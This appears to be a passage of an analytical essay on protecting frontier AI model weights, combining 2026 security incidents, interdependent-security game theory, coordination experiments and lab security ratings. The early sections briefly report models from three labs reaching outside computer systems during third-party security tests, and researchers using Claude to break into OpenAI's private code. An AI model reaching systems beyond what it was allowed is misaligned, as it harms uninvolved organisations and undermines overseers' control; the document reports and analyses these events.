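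Anthropic was partly responsible for the failure because it decided who could use the model and what they needed to log in. The Next Web describes the incident as as much a failure by the vendor as a failure to govern the model. Anthropic also bore most of the visible loss. The news embarrassed the company during a legal dispute with the US Department of Defense over how safely it could control its AI. If the group had used the model to attack computers, outsiders would have borne much of the loss.

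The group reached only an interface, but the same lapse at an organisation with a copy of the weights could have done permanent damage. The number of people with access matters in both cases, though far fewer people need access to the weights than need to use the model.

### One testing firm and three labs

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had affected outside computer systems during security tests. All three had hired the same testing firm, Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the incidents to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The test setup failed, and none of the three labs reported that outsiders had reached its weights.

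Responsibility for the incidents is hard to assign. OpenAI (2026) attributed its incident to a configuration mistake at Irregular. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with the firm, which suggests that neither side had checked what the other assumed. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, monitors them and decides when to stop them. Clearer contract terms might have settled who was responsible for the lab's own checks, which are a second layer of protection.

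The organisations whose systems the models reached bore the direct loss. They had no contract with Irregular and may never have heard of it. None of the companies would tell Martin whether any affected organisation was considering legal action.

Irregular was a single point of failure for the labs, like a chip or software library that every holder uses. Suppose each testing firm has a 10% chance of making such a mistake in a year. If three labs use three independent firms, there is a 27% chance that at least one lab has an incident, but only a 0.1% chance that all three do. If they share one firm, both chances are 10%. Sharing a firm therefore makes incidents rarer but more widespread, while the expected number of affected labs stays at 0.3.

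A shared supplier can also pass on lessons from a mistake quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, added safeguards to the environment and began writing guidance for the whole industry. But its clients depended on Irregular to tell them what had happened, and it refused to say publicly whether the mistake had affected any other clients.

Using another tester would not have eliminated the risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that summer in its own tests of models from OpenAI and another lab. Each lab's models also posed a risk to outsiders, so careless suppliers were only part of the problem.

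Irregular's staff helped write major reports on protecting weights, including RAND's 2024 study. The firm also sells security services to the labs that those reports advise, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The incidents show that even an expert supplier can make mistakes, so a lab cannot judge a supplier's effort by its reputation alone. They don't show that the advice in the reports is wrong.

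### The limits of evidence from incidents

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of weights, and Mercor and Irregular don't normally have copies to steal. An organisation that holds a copy may take much more care, so the security record of data contractors and testers is a poor guide to how well cloud providers protect weights.

After any breach, people can call the place where the attackers got through the weakest link. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". Testing such a claim would mean measuring each party's protection in advance, then checking whether attackers got through the least protected one. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the 2026 incidents. Mercor may have been no more careless than thousands of other LiteLLM users. It may have installed the update during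 the wrong 40 minutes, or had data that was more valuable to an extortionist.

Unsuccessful attacks rarely become public, so outsiders can't calculate how often attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on cloud providers and 10 on data contractors, and succeed once against each group. The public record would show one breach of each kind, although the contractors' defences failed ten times as often per attempt. If the numbers of attempts were reversed, the record would be the same, but the cloud providers would be the weaker link.

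Many successful attacks go unreported as well. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks internet threats, listed Mercor on 1 April as the first organisation to officially confirm that TeamPCP's campaign had breached it. Mercor had described itself as one of thousands affected. In October, users downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times, but Martin found that no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach. Many of those downloads may have been automated or harmless, so the number of breaches is unknown.

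Some breaches are more likely to become public than others. Extortionists threaten to publish what they stole, and the group that used Mythos showed journalists that it had access, but spies keep quiet. Suppose extortionists break into ten careless vendors and spies break into ten careful ones. If the public learns of nine of the extortionists' break-ins and one of the spies', careless vendors will account for 90% of known breaches but only half of the real ones. A lab that set its security budget from news reports would then spend too much on its careless vendors and too little on the places where spies get in.

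One of those places may be the lab itself. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This was a security test, and private code is not the same as weights. But in the models so far, the lab is mostly the careful party and the supplier the careless one, because the lab has more to lose. Even so, a lab can have high security costs because it has many employees, systems and entrances to protect. If its own defences are the weakest, better security at its suppliers will not keep its weights safe.

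## Coordination failure and tipping

A supplier has less reason to spend money on security if it believes intruders could easily get into the lab's network and steal the weights there anyway. The lab can reason the same way about the supplier, so both may stay careless. This is a coordination failure rather than free riding, because each would pay for better security if it could count on the other to do the same.

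### Two parties that can expose each other

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security* with airlines in mind. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but at the time only El Al also screened bags transferred from other airlines. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) generalised the model in *Interdependent Security* and gave the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie as an example. In Malta, terrorists checked in a bag containing the bomb. It travelled through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it because each airline assumed that someone had done so in Malta.

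In the two-party model, each party either invests in security, at a cost of c, or does nothing. A party that does nothing has a probability p of suffering a direct loss L, which investing would prevent. It also exposes the other party to a probability q of losing L, which that party's own investment can't prevent. Each party can lose L only once.

Suppose L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.3. A party's expected cost then depends on what both parties do:

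| | Other party invests | Other party does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | c | c + qL = c + 30 |
| Do not invest | pL = 20 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 44 |

If the other party invests, investing is worthwhile when c < pL = 20. If the other party does not, investing is worthwhile when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L = 14. The threshold falls because removing a party's own risk helps only if the other party's carelessness would not have caused the loss anyway.

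At a cost of 17, there are therefore two Nash equilibria. If both parties invest, each pays 17, and neither would gain by stopping. If neither invests, each has an expected cost of 44, but a party that invested alone would raise its own cost to 47. Other costs lead to different problems:

| Cost of investing | What the parties do | What would be best for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | Both invest | Both invest |
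| 14 to 20 | Both invest or neither does | Both invest |
| 20 to 44 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 44 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

Between 14 and 20, each party needs only a good reason to believe that the other will invest. Between 20 and 44, that belief is not enough, because each party does better by not investing even if the other invests. Kunreuther and Heal compare this range to the prisoner's dilemma. Only a change in the parties' costs or losses would help there, so it is worth finding out which range a careless supplier is in before trying to reassure it.

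In a pure weakest-link game, one party's effort achieves nothing on its own, so zero effort by everyone is always an equilibrium. In this model, a party that invests alone still removes its own direct risk, so parties take cheap precautions whatever the others do.

Applying the model to weights is an inference, and some of its assumptions fit better than others. The model depends on the assumption that a party can lose only once. If two losses did twice as much damage as one, the threshold would always be 20, and neither party's choice would affect the other's. Weights roughly satisfy this assumption, since a second theft of the same file usually adds less damage than the first. The model also assumes that both parties lose the same amount, which is less realistic because a lab generally has more to lose than a contractor.

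### Why ten parties are harder to coordinate than two

In a computer network, one unprotected machine can infect all the others. If k other parties are unprotected, the threshold becomes p(1 − q)ᵏL. With the same numbers, the threshold is 14 when one other party is unprotected, 9.8 when two are and 0.8 when nine are. Ten unprotected parties would each have an expected cost of 97. They could cut this to 17 each if they all invested, but none would pay even 1 to be the first to invest.

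The fall is much smaller for airlines, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. With ten airlines and the same p and q, the threshold for investing alone is 14.7. Model weights are probably closer to the computer case, since one malicious software update or stolen login can expose many organisations, as happened in the LiteLLM attacks.

Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no higher than p in computer networks, because a virus has to infect one machine before it can reach the next. A q of 0.3 violates this assumption, but it may be realistic for a contractor that has little worth stealing but has a login that gives access to another party's data. If q were 0.2, the threshold for investing alone among ten parties would be 2.7, still far below 20.

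Larger groups also need much more trust. At a cost of 17, a party in a group of two should invest if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. In a group of ten, it has to be about 94% confident in each of the other nine, assuming that they decide independently. If even one party is known not to invest, investing is worthwhile for the others only at a cost below 14, so at 17 it would be a bad choice for all of them.

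### How a few parties can tip the rest

If enough parties invest in security, investing may become worthwhile for all the others. Economists call this tipping. Heal and Kunreuther illustrate it with three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 from a bomb. Airline 3 has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, while airlines 1 and 2 have a 10% chance of passing one to each other or to airline 3. Investing costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3.

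When nobody else invests, investing is worth only 63 to airline 1 or 2, which is less than it costs, so neither invests. If airline 3 invests, investing becomes worth at least 90 to each of them, and both invest too. Their expected costs then fall from 433 to 85 each, and airline 3's fall from 352 to 200. But airline 3 would not invest first on its own, because investing alone costs it 200 and is worth only 162 to it. An industry association or a government could require it to invest, or the other two airlines could pay it the 38 difference and still have much lower costs than before.

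The change can also spread one party at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If airline 2's cost of investing were 95 instead of 85, airline 3's investment alone would not persuade it to invest. But airline 1 would still follow airline 3, and with both of them protected, investing would be worth 100 to airline 2, so it would invest too.

Under their assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the parties that create the most risk for others. They also claim that this group is the cheapest to persuade, but their proof shows only that the cheapest group has no unnecessary members. A small change to their example shows that the claim can fail. Suppose investing costs 69 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 195 for airline 3. Investing first is worth 162 to airline 3, so persuading it to do so would cost 33. Persuading airline 1 to go first would cost only 6. Investing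 would then be worth 70 to airline 2, and once airline 2 had invested, it would be worth 200 to airline 3, so both would follow without being paid. The cheapest place to start can therefore be a small party that is already close to investing.

Tipping depends on the risks being uneven. Among the ten identical parties with a cost of 17, the tenth would invest only after the other nine had, so no small group could prompt the rest to invest.

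It also depends on investors remaining exposed to others. If investing protected a party completely, as El Al's screening of transferred bags does, it would be worth more when the other party was careless. In the two-party example, investing would be worth 44 with a careless partner and 20 with a careful one. At a cost of 30, one party would invest and the other would not. Confidential computing could have this effect between a lab and its cloud provider, because a lab that no longer depended on the provider's care would have less reason to respond to how careful the provider was.

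### Who could tip the protection of weights

A large cloud provider is one candidate, because it may hold weights for several labs and run computers for their contractors. Suppose ten contractors use the same provider. Each has a direct risk of 0.2 and would lose 100, as before. A careless provider exposes each contractor to a 30% risk of loss, while a careless contractor exposes each of the others to only 1%. Security is then worth 12.8 to a contractor if everyone else is careless, and 18.3 if only the provider is careful. If security costs each contractor 17, all ten would invest if the provider did. If one contractor invested instead, the value of security to the others would rise only from 12.8 to 12.9.

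These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each contractor exposed the others to a 3% risk instead of 1%, the provider's investment would raise the value of investing to only 15.2, and no contractor would invest.

A lab with many suppliers could play the same role. It shares confidential material with all of them, and protecting a supplier's copy achieves little if thieves can easily get the material from the lab. But the suppliers may not be able to observe much of what the lab does.

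Large labs and cloud providers also have strong reasons to invest in security, so some may have done so already. If they have, any supplier that is still careless will need more than their example to improve. Newer cloud companies that specialise in AI may be better candidates for tipping others into investing, since they hold valuable data for many customers and, as the Atlantic Council warned, may have less mature security.

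Attackers who choose their targets make tipping easier, because each party that protects itself leaves the rest more exposed. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of houses with visible burglar alarms. Suppose a thief will rob one of ten labs at random, avoiding any that are visibly well protected. A robbery costs the victim 100, and protection costs 15. At first each lab's expected loss is 10, so none invests. After four have invested, the expected loss for each of the other six is 16.7, so they all invest too.

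As in the earlier examples of over-protection, the labs would together pay 150 to prevent a loss of 100. Tipping would therefore be worthwhile only if a theft also caused outsiders more than 50 in harm.

### Experiments with groups of students

Economists have tested coordination with the minimum-effort game, in which each player's earnings depend on the lowest number anyone chooses. The best-known study is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the study's design and results in detail.

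In each round of an experiment at Texas A&M University, undergraduates in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest number.

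All players choosing 7 was an equilibrium and the best outcome for everybody. But the lowest choice was 1 in every large group after the third round, and by the tenth round 72% of the players had chosen 1. Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together, with 90% of players reaching 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, there was no clear trend.

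The large groups probably failed because players were uncertain what the others would choose, not because they misunderstood the game. When the experimenters stopped charging for higher numbers, 96% of players chose 7 by the fifth round. With the charge in place, choosing 7 instead of 1 risked losing as much as a player could gain. If the others in a group of 16 chose independently between 1 and 7, then 7 was the better bet only for a player who was more than 95% sure that each of the other 15 would choose 7.

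Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of this and similar experiments:

| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Large organisations sometimes coordinate well, and Weber suspected that this was partly because they had started small. He tested this with groups that began with two players and grew to 12, almost always by one player at a time. In nine groups, newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of these groups were still at 7 at full size, three had fallen to 1, and the other three were in between. All five groups that started with 12 players fell to 1.

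Newcomers' knowledge of the past seems to have been crucial. In three more groups, newcomers did not know what had happened before they joined, and all three groups had fallen to a lowest choice of 1 by the time they had eight players. With so few groups, the differences are only weakly significant when each group counts as one observation. In another experiment, Weber let four managers decide how quickly to add players, and all four went too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

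Higher rewards can help a group recover after it has failed to coordinate. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put students into imaginary firms of four employees, where each employee's bonus depended on the lowest effort in the firm. The bonuses were low at first, and most firms fell to the lowest effort level. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. The improvements mostly lasted after the bonus fell again. Raising the bonus still helped firms with a long history of failure, but less. Simply restarting the game did not help.

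Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to change together. Almost all employees tried harder in response, and many of those who hesitated soon followed. If this applied to lab suppliers, a modest reward that all of them knew about might achieve more than a large one offered privately to a few.

Temporary rewards may not always have lasting effects. In the earlier experiment, when van Huyck and colleagues brought back the charge for higher numbers, their large groups collapsed again, and 84% of players had chosen 1 within five rounds. Group size may explain the difference, as may the fact that employees in Brandts and Cooper's firms could see one another's individual efforts. However, van Huyck and colleagues found that announcing everyone's choices made little difference in large groups.

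Groups can also succeed by excluding careless members. In experiments by Arno Riedl and his co-authors, players chose whom to interact with. Those who made high efforts excluded those who didn't, and the excluded players learned to make more effort. Even large groups reached the best equilibrium. Kunreuther and Heal similarly proposed that an airline association could require members to screen all bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. Meta's pause in its work with Mercor was a form of exclusion, but it came only after a breach revealed a problem.

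### From students to companies

The students played for a few dollars, and most could not talk to each other. Companies can hold meetings, sign contracts and choose their partners, so they may do better than anonymous groups of the same size. But Weber notes that talking helps small groups and that large ones still find coordination difficult.

Brandts and Cooper cite a case study of Continental Airlines, which rewarded staff across the company for improving on-time arrivals in the 1990s. One late flight can delay others by tying up gates, crews and connecting passengers. The case study attributes much of the plan's success to the fact that it covered everyone, so employees could expect colleagues elsewhere to make an effort too. However, this evidence comes from a single company that employed everyone involved.

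Companies protecting weights have two disadvantages that the students did not. The students learned the lowest choice after every round, while a lab may not discover for years that a supplier was careless. The students also all wanted the same outcome, unlike the lab and the supplier in the example of Varian's model. The experiments are relevant to how the lab and supplier might get stuck below the supplier's preferred effort of 0.69, but not to how they might get above it.

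Larger groups have more trouble coordinating. This finding is the most likely to carry over, since it appeared in several experiments and has a simple explanation. The group size at which coordination fails probably depends on the rewards and on what people know about each other. A lab could reasonably take Weber's results as a reason to add suppliers gradually and show each new one how the existing ones protect their systems, but the experiments do not show how many suppliers would be too many.

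### Moving one after another

Varian showed that if one party chooses first and the other sees its effort before choosing, the only weakest-link equilibrium left is the best one. If the supplier goes first, it chooses its preferred effort of 0.69, knowing that the lab will match any effort up to 3.00. If the lab goes first, it also chooses 0.69, because the supplier won't match anything higher. Varian credits Hirshleifer with using this reasoning in 1983 to argue that the best equilibrium was the one to expect.

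Going first also solves the coordination problem in Kunreuther and Heal's model when investing costs 17. A party that goes first and invests knows that the other will follow, so it pays 17 instead of 44. But going first can't resolve a disagreement about how much security is worth paying for. At a cost of 25, the second party would do better not to invest, and in Varian's example the gap between 0.69 and the social optimum of 2.40 remains.

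Varian's argument also requires the second party to see what the first has done, and security effort is often hard for outsiders to see. A careless supplier has reason to describe its controls the same way a careful one would. In the two-party example, a party that does not invest pays 44 if the other doesn't either, but only 20 if the other does, so it gains 24 by falsely convincing the other that it is secure. Without evidence such as an audit, the second party learns little from the first one's promise and is in almost the same position as if they had chosen simultaneously.

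Two parties may both end up investing even if each can only partly see what the other does. If investing costs 17, the party that invests first loses 3 compared with doing nothing if the other doesn't notice, but gains 27 if the other notices and follows. Investing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being noticed is above 10%.

A longer sequence is much more fragile. Suppose ten parties choose in turn, and each invests only if it sees that all the earlier ones have done so, which requires 45 separate observations. If each observation succeeds 99% of the time, all ten invest 64% of the time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten invest less than 1% of the time. A lab that wants its suppliers to follow its lead would do better to show its security to all of them directly than to rely on each one to judge all those before it.

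### Experts and naive defenders

The discussion so far has assumed that every party understands how its security depends on the others. *Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2010) models networks in which only some users do. Experts take the other users' behaviour into account, while naive users consider only their own costs and risks. Adding experts does not always make such a network safer, because an expert may free ride or decide that protection is pointless.

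Kunreuther and Heal's model shows how this might happen. A naive party with a direct risk of 0.2 and a possible loss of 100 invests whenever the cost is below 20, because it ignores the risk from others. At a cost of 17, ten naive parties would all invest and reach the best equilibrium without needing to trust one another, while ten experts could get stuck with none investing.

A mixed group can lose some of this advantage. Suppose one expert depends on nine naive parties, each with a 10% chance of having costs too high for it to invest. The expert doesn't know which ones will invest. Allowing for the risk from all nine, it values its own investment at 15.2, less than the cost of 17, so it does not invest, although a naive party in the same position would.

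This decision saves the expert 1.8 but adds about 23 to the expected loss of each of the other nine parties. A lab's security team could make a similar calculation if it knew how careless some of the lab's suppliers were. Its expertise would help the lab avoid wasting money, but spending less might leave the suppliers and everyone else less safe.

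## Harm to outsiders and competition between labs

Even if the lab and its supplier trusted each other completely and chose the efforts that were best for the two of them together, they would spend too little on security, because they would count only their own losses. If a thief used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, patients would suffer, and neither company would necessarily pay for the damage. The external harm is the part of the damage that falls on people outside the lab and its suppliers.

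### Adding outsiders to the example

In the weakest-link example, the lab gains 20 and the supplier 2 if the weights stay safe, and the pair does best when each makes an effort of 2.40. If a theft would also do 200 worth of harm to outsiders, the total at stake rises from 22 to 222, while each unit of security still costs 2. The social optimum is therefore where 222 × e^(−x) = 2, which gives an effort of ln 111, or 4.71, each.

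| Effort by each party | Chance of staying secure | Combined payoff of lab and supplier | Expected harm to outsiders | Payoff minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, the best equilibrium | 0.50 | 9.6 | 100 | −90.4 |
| 2.40, best for lab and supplier | 0.91 | 15.2 | 18.2 | −3.0 |
| 4.71, best for everyone | 0.99 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

Going from 2.40 to 4.71 would cost the two companies 2.8 and save outsiders 16.4. Trust between the companies can't produce this increase, because at 2.40 both are already doing what is best for the pair. But outsiders get most of their benefit from the earlier increase from 0.69 to 2.40, which the companies make for their own reasons. Somebody who cared only about the public would still have good reason to start with the supplier.

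When the optimum took only the two companies into account, the lab's preferred effort of 3.00 was above it, and only the supplier was holding security back. With an external harm of 200, 3.00 is well below the optimum, so the lab is holding security back too. The lab's preferred effort is too low once the external harm passes 18, which is less than the lab's own stake.

Counting harm to outsiders also changes the result for the total-effort case, where the supplier's free riding had done almost no damage. The optimal total effort rises from 3.09 to 5.40, but the lab still stops at 3.00, which leaves outsiders with an expected loss of 10.

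Nobody knows how much harm a stolen frontier model would do, but a rough estimate is still useful in this example. If the external harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the optimal weakest-link effort would be 6.92 each, so ten times the harm calls for only about 50% more effort. This assumes that each unit of effort removes 63% of the remaining risk. If the last few routes into a lab are much harder to close than the first, extra security will take more effort than the example suggests.

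### Nevo's two reasons for under-investment

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, makes a similar case without the algebra. Nevo concedes that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that two things keep them from investing as much as society would want. First, they bear only a fraction of the potential harm. If a foreign power hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. That example is about tampering, but a lab might also lose no revenue if a state quietly copied its weights.

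Second, the leading American labs compete intensely, so a lab that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security measure costs each of two rival labs 3 and saves each of them 4 in expected losses. It also slows research, so a lab that adopts it alone loses 5 worth of business to the other. Each lab's payoff then depends on what both do:

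| | Rival adopts | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 1 | −4 |
| Do not adopt | 5 | 0 |

Each lab does better by not adopting the measure, whatever its rival does, so both get a payoff of 0 when they could have had 1 if both had adopted it. Unlike in cases of tipping, adoption by one lab doesn't encourage the other to follow, because the other can take the first lab's customers by not adopting.

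The result changes if customers or recruits punish carelessness. If a lab gained only 0.5 instead of 5 by skipping the measure when its rival had adopted it, it would do better to adopt the measure too. The labs would then have a coordination problem, which trust could solve.

External harm and competition also need different remedies. A binding agreement between the two labs would get this measure adopted. But neither lab would want an agreement to adopt a measure that cost each lab 3 and saved each lab 2, even if it saved outsiders 50.

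### Do labs already have enough reason to invest?

One reply to Nevo is that a lab will guard its weights anyway because they are among its most valuable possessions. The labs do take espionage seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that they have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter it.

But Nevo already grants that the incentive is strong. The argument about external harm fails only if the lab's own loss from a theft is close to everyone's combined loss. That could be true if a commercial rival stole the weights and used them only to undercut the lab. It is much less likely if a state stole them for its hackers, since the lab might lose few customers. A model's commercial value also falls when a better one comes out, while its ability to do harm may fall more slowly. And a data contractor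 or cloud provider does not own the intellectual property, so this motive is weaker for suppliers, which is where it matters most in the weakest-link model.

Another reply is that the market rewards security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

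This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it covers responsible practices in general, not the protection of weights. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. Customers have limited reason to pay for protecting weights, because a theft neither stops them from using the model nor exposes their data. They would also struggle to compare labs' security, because labs keep many of the details private.

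Governments have a better reason to pay, since they must deal with the consequences of a theft. They are also large customers. Nevo cites a rise of almost 1,200%, to $4.6 billion, in the value of US federal AI contracts in the year to August 2023. But paying to secure one copy doesn't protect the others, and paying the lab alone would leave the supplier's effort at 0.69.

The argument about competition is harder to test. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences", according to a transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. That supports the claim that delay hurts a lab commercially, but Anthropic delayed because it was worried about safety and starting a race, not about theft.

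Rivals can avoid the disadvantage by acting together. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a rare joint statement bringing forward their upgrade to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, from "several years out" to 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The labs were responding to a threat that the National Security Agency had just made public. Their statement shows that they can cooperate under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on expensive protection for weights.

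### How well the labs protect their weights now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Other outlets report slightly different ratings. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) both put the companies at or just below SL3. Mehta puts them below SL3 in the article's summary but "at or below" it in the text.

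The stronger version may come from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". "At or just below" is probably the best reading of the reviews themselves. The difference matters mainly for criminal gangs and insiders, whom SL3 should stop, because on either reading the labs are not ready for an attack by a capable state.

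The report of this rating relies on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reviewers without such access could miss both defences and weaknesses.

Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 nevertheless supports the main finding. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic's description of its protections also fits a rating at or just below that level.

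The August report lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so readers can't judge how much protection the controls provide. The company also expects the weights to become harder to protect, because it is adding computers from providers whose security varies, attackers are gaining better tools, and its efforts to block distillation and other misuse make stealing the weights more attractive.

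The report also discloses that in April, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview and other models. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks, but not to its weights. This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported that month, although the two accounts differ on how access was gained.

The labs' published commitments are no stricter than these ratings. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from Nevo's reading of the policies those labs published in 2025.

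| Lab | Published position on security | Rating reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protect against criminals and corporate spies, but not yet against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks (August 2026) | At or just below SL3 |
| OpenAI | No specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely (2025) | At or just below SL3 |
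| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties (2025) | None reported |

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have about the same level of protection, though they have made quite different promises, so a lab's commitments are a poor guide to its security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) emphasises that the researchers who reached OpenAI's private code in September, though apparently not its weights, came from a small firm in India rather than a state.

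None of this proves that the labs are under-investing. SL3 would be the right level if going further cost more than the harm it prevented. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' spending on security does not match their own warnings about AI. Her criticism is reasonable, because a lab that expects a stolen model to be catastrophic expects very large harm to outsiders. Such a lab cannot justify protection that stops only criminals unless stronger protection is unavailable or extremely expensive.

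### Can one lab slow down alone?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

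The decision counts against a strict version of Nevo's argument, in which no lab would ever accept a delay for security unless its rivals did the same. But the delay may have set Anthropic back only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

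Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI. The group estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait that holds up research can therefore matter more than a longer one that affects a single training run. These figures describe AI's progress and don't measure how much safer the weights will be in January or how much business Anthropic will lose.

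One reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause was real, speculating that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader guessed in reply that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

Anthropic also may not have been acting alone. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A lab that waits falls less far behind if its main rival is also waiting, even for a different reason.

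Amodei does not seem to think that one lab can slow down for long. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports him suggesting that Anthropic will not simply watch competitors pass it and hopes to encourage a wider slowdown. He could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but he wants legislation that would let the government block the training of models without adequate safeguards. This is close to Nevo's position, since Anthropic accepted a limited setback alone but wants rules for everyone before accepting a larger one.

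A single delay also sets a lab back much less than a permanent slowdown. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rival. A six-week delay would reduce its lead by at most about half. If better security permanently slowed its research by 10%, it would lose the whole lead in 30 months, or in a year if the slowdown were 25%. The November decision does not show that a lab would accept a permanent slowdown.

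### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars, which is the main public figure for the cost of high security. That figure covers building entire facilities, presumably including the land, power and chips that a lab needs at any level of security. The extra cost of SL5 is probably smaller, but Nevo does not give it separately. There appears to be no comparable public estimate for SL4.

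Even very expensive security could be worth paying for. Suppose the extra security cost $20 billion over a data centre's lifetime and lowered the chance of a theft over that period by 20 percentage points. A lab that would lose $30 billion from a theft could expect to save only $6 billion, so it would refuse to pay. If the theft would also do $170 billion of harm to outsiders, the expected saving for the lab and outsiders together would be $40 billion, twice the cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lab's refusal to pay for SL5 is weak evidence that SL5 is too expensive for society.

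The effect on research speed is even less certain. According to Mehta, Rosen believes that better protection would require labs to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Such measures could slow model development, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much. Jain and colleagues attribute a 10% to 20% slowdown to confidential computing, but that is only one measure, and the figure is for answering customers. Anthropic's six weeks are perhaps the closest available indication of the delay, although some of that time went to alignment work.

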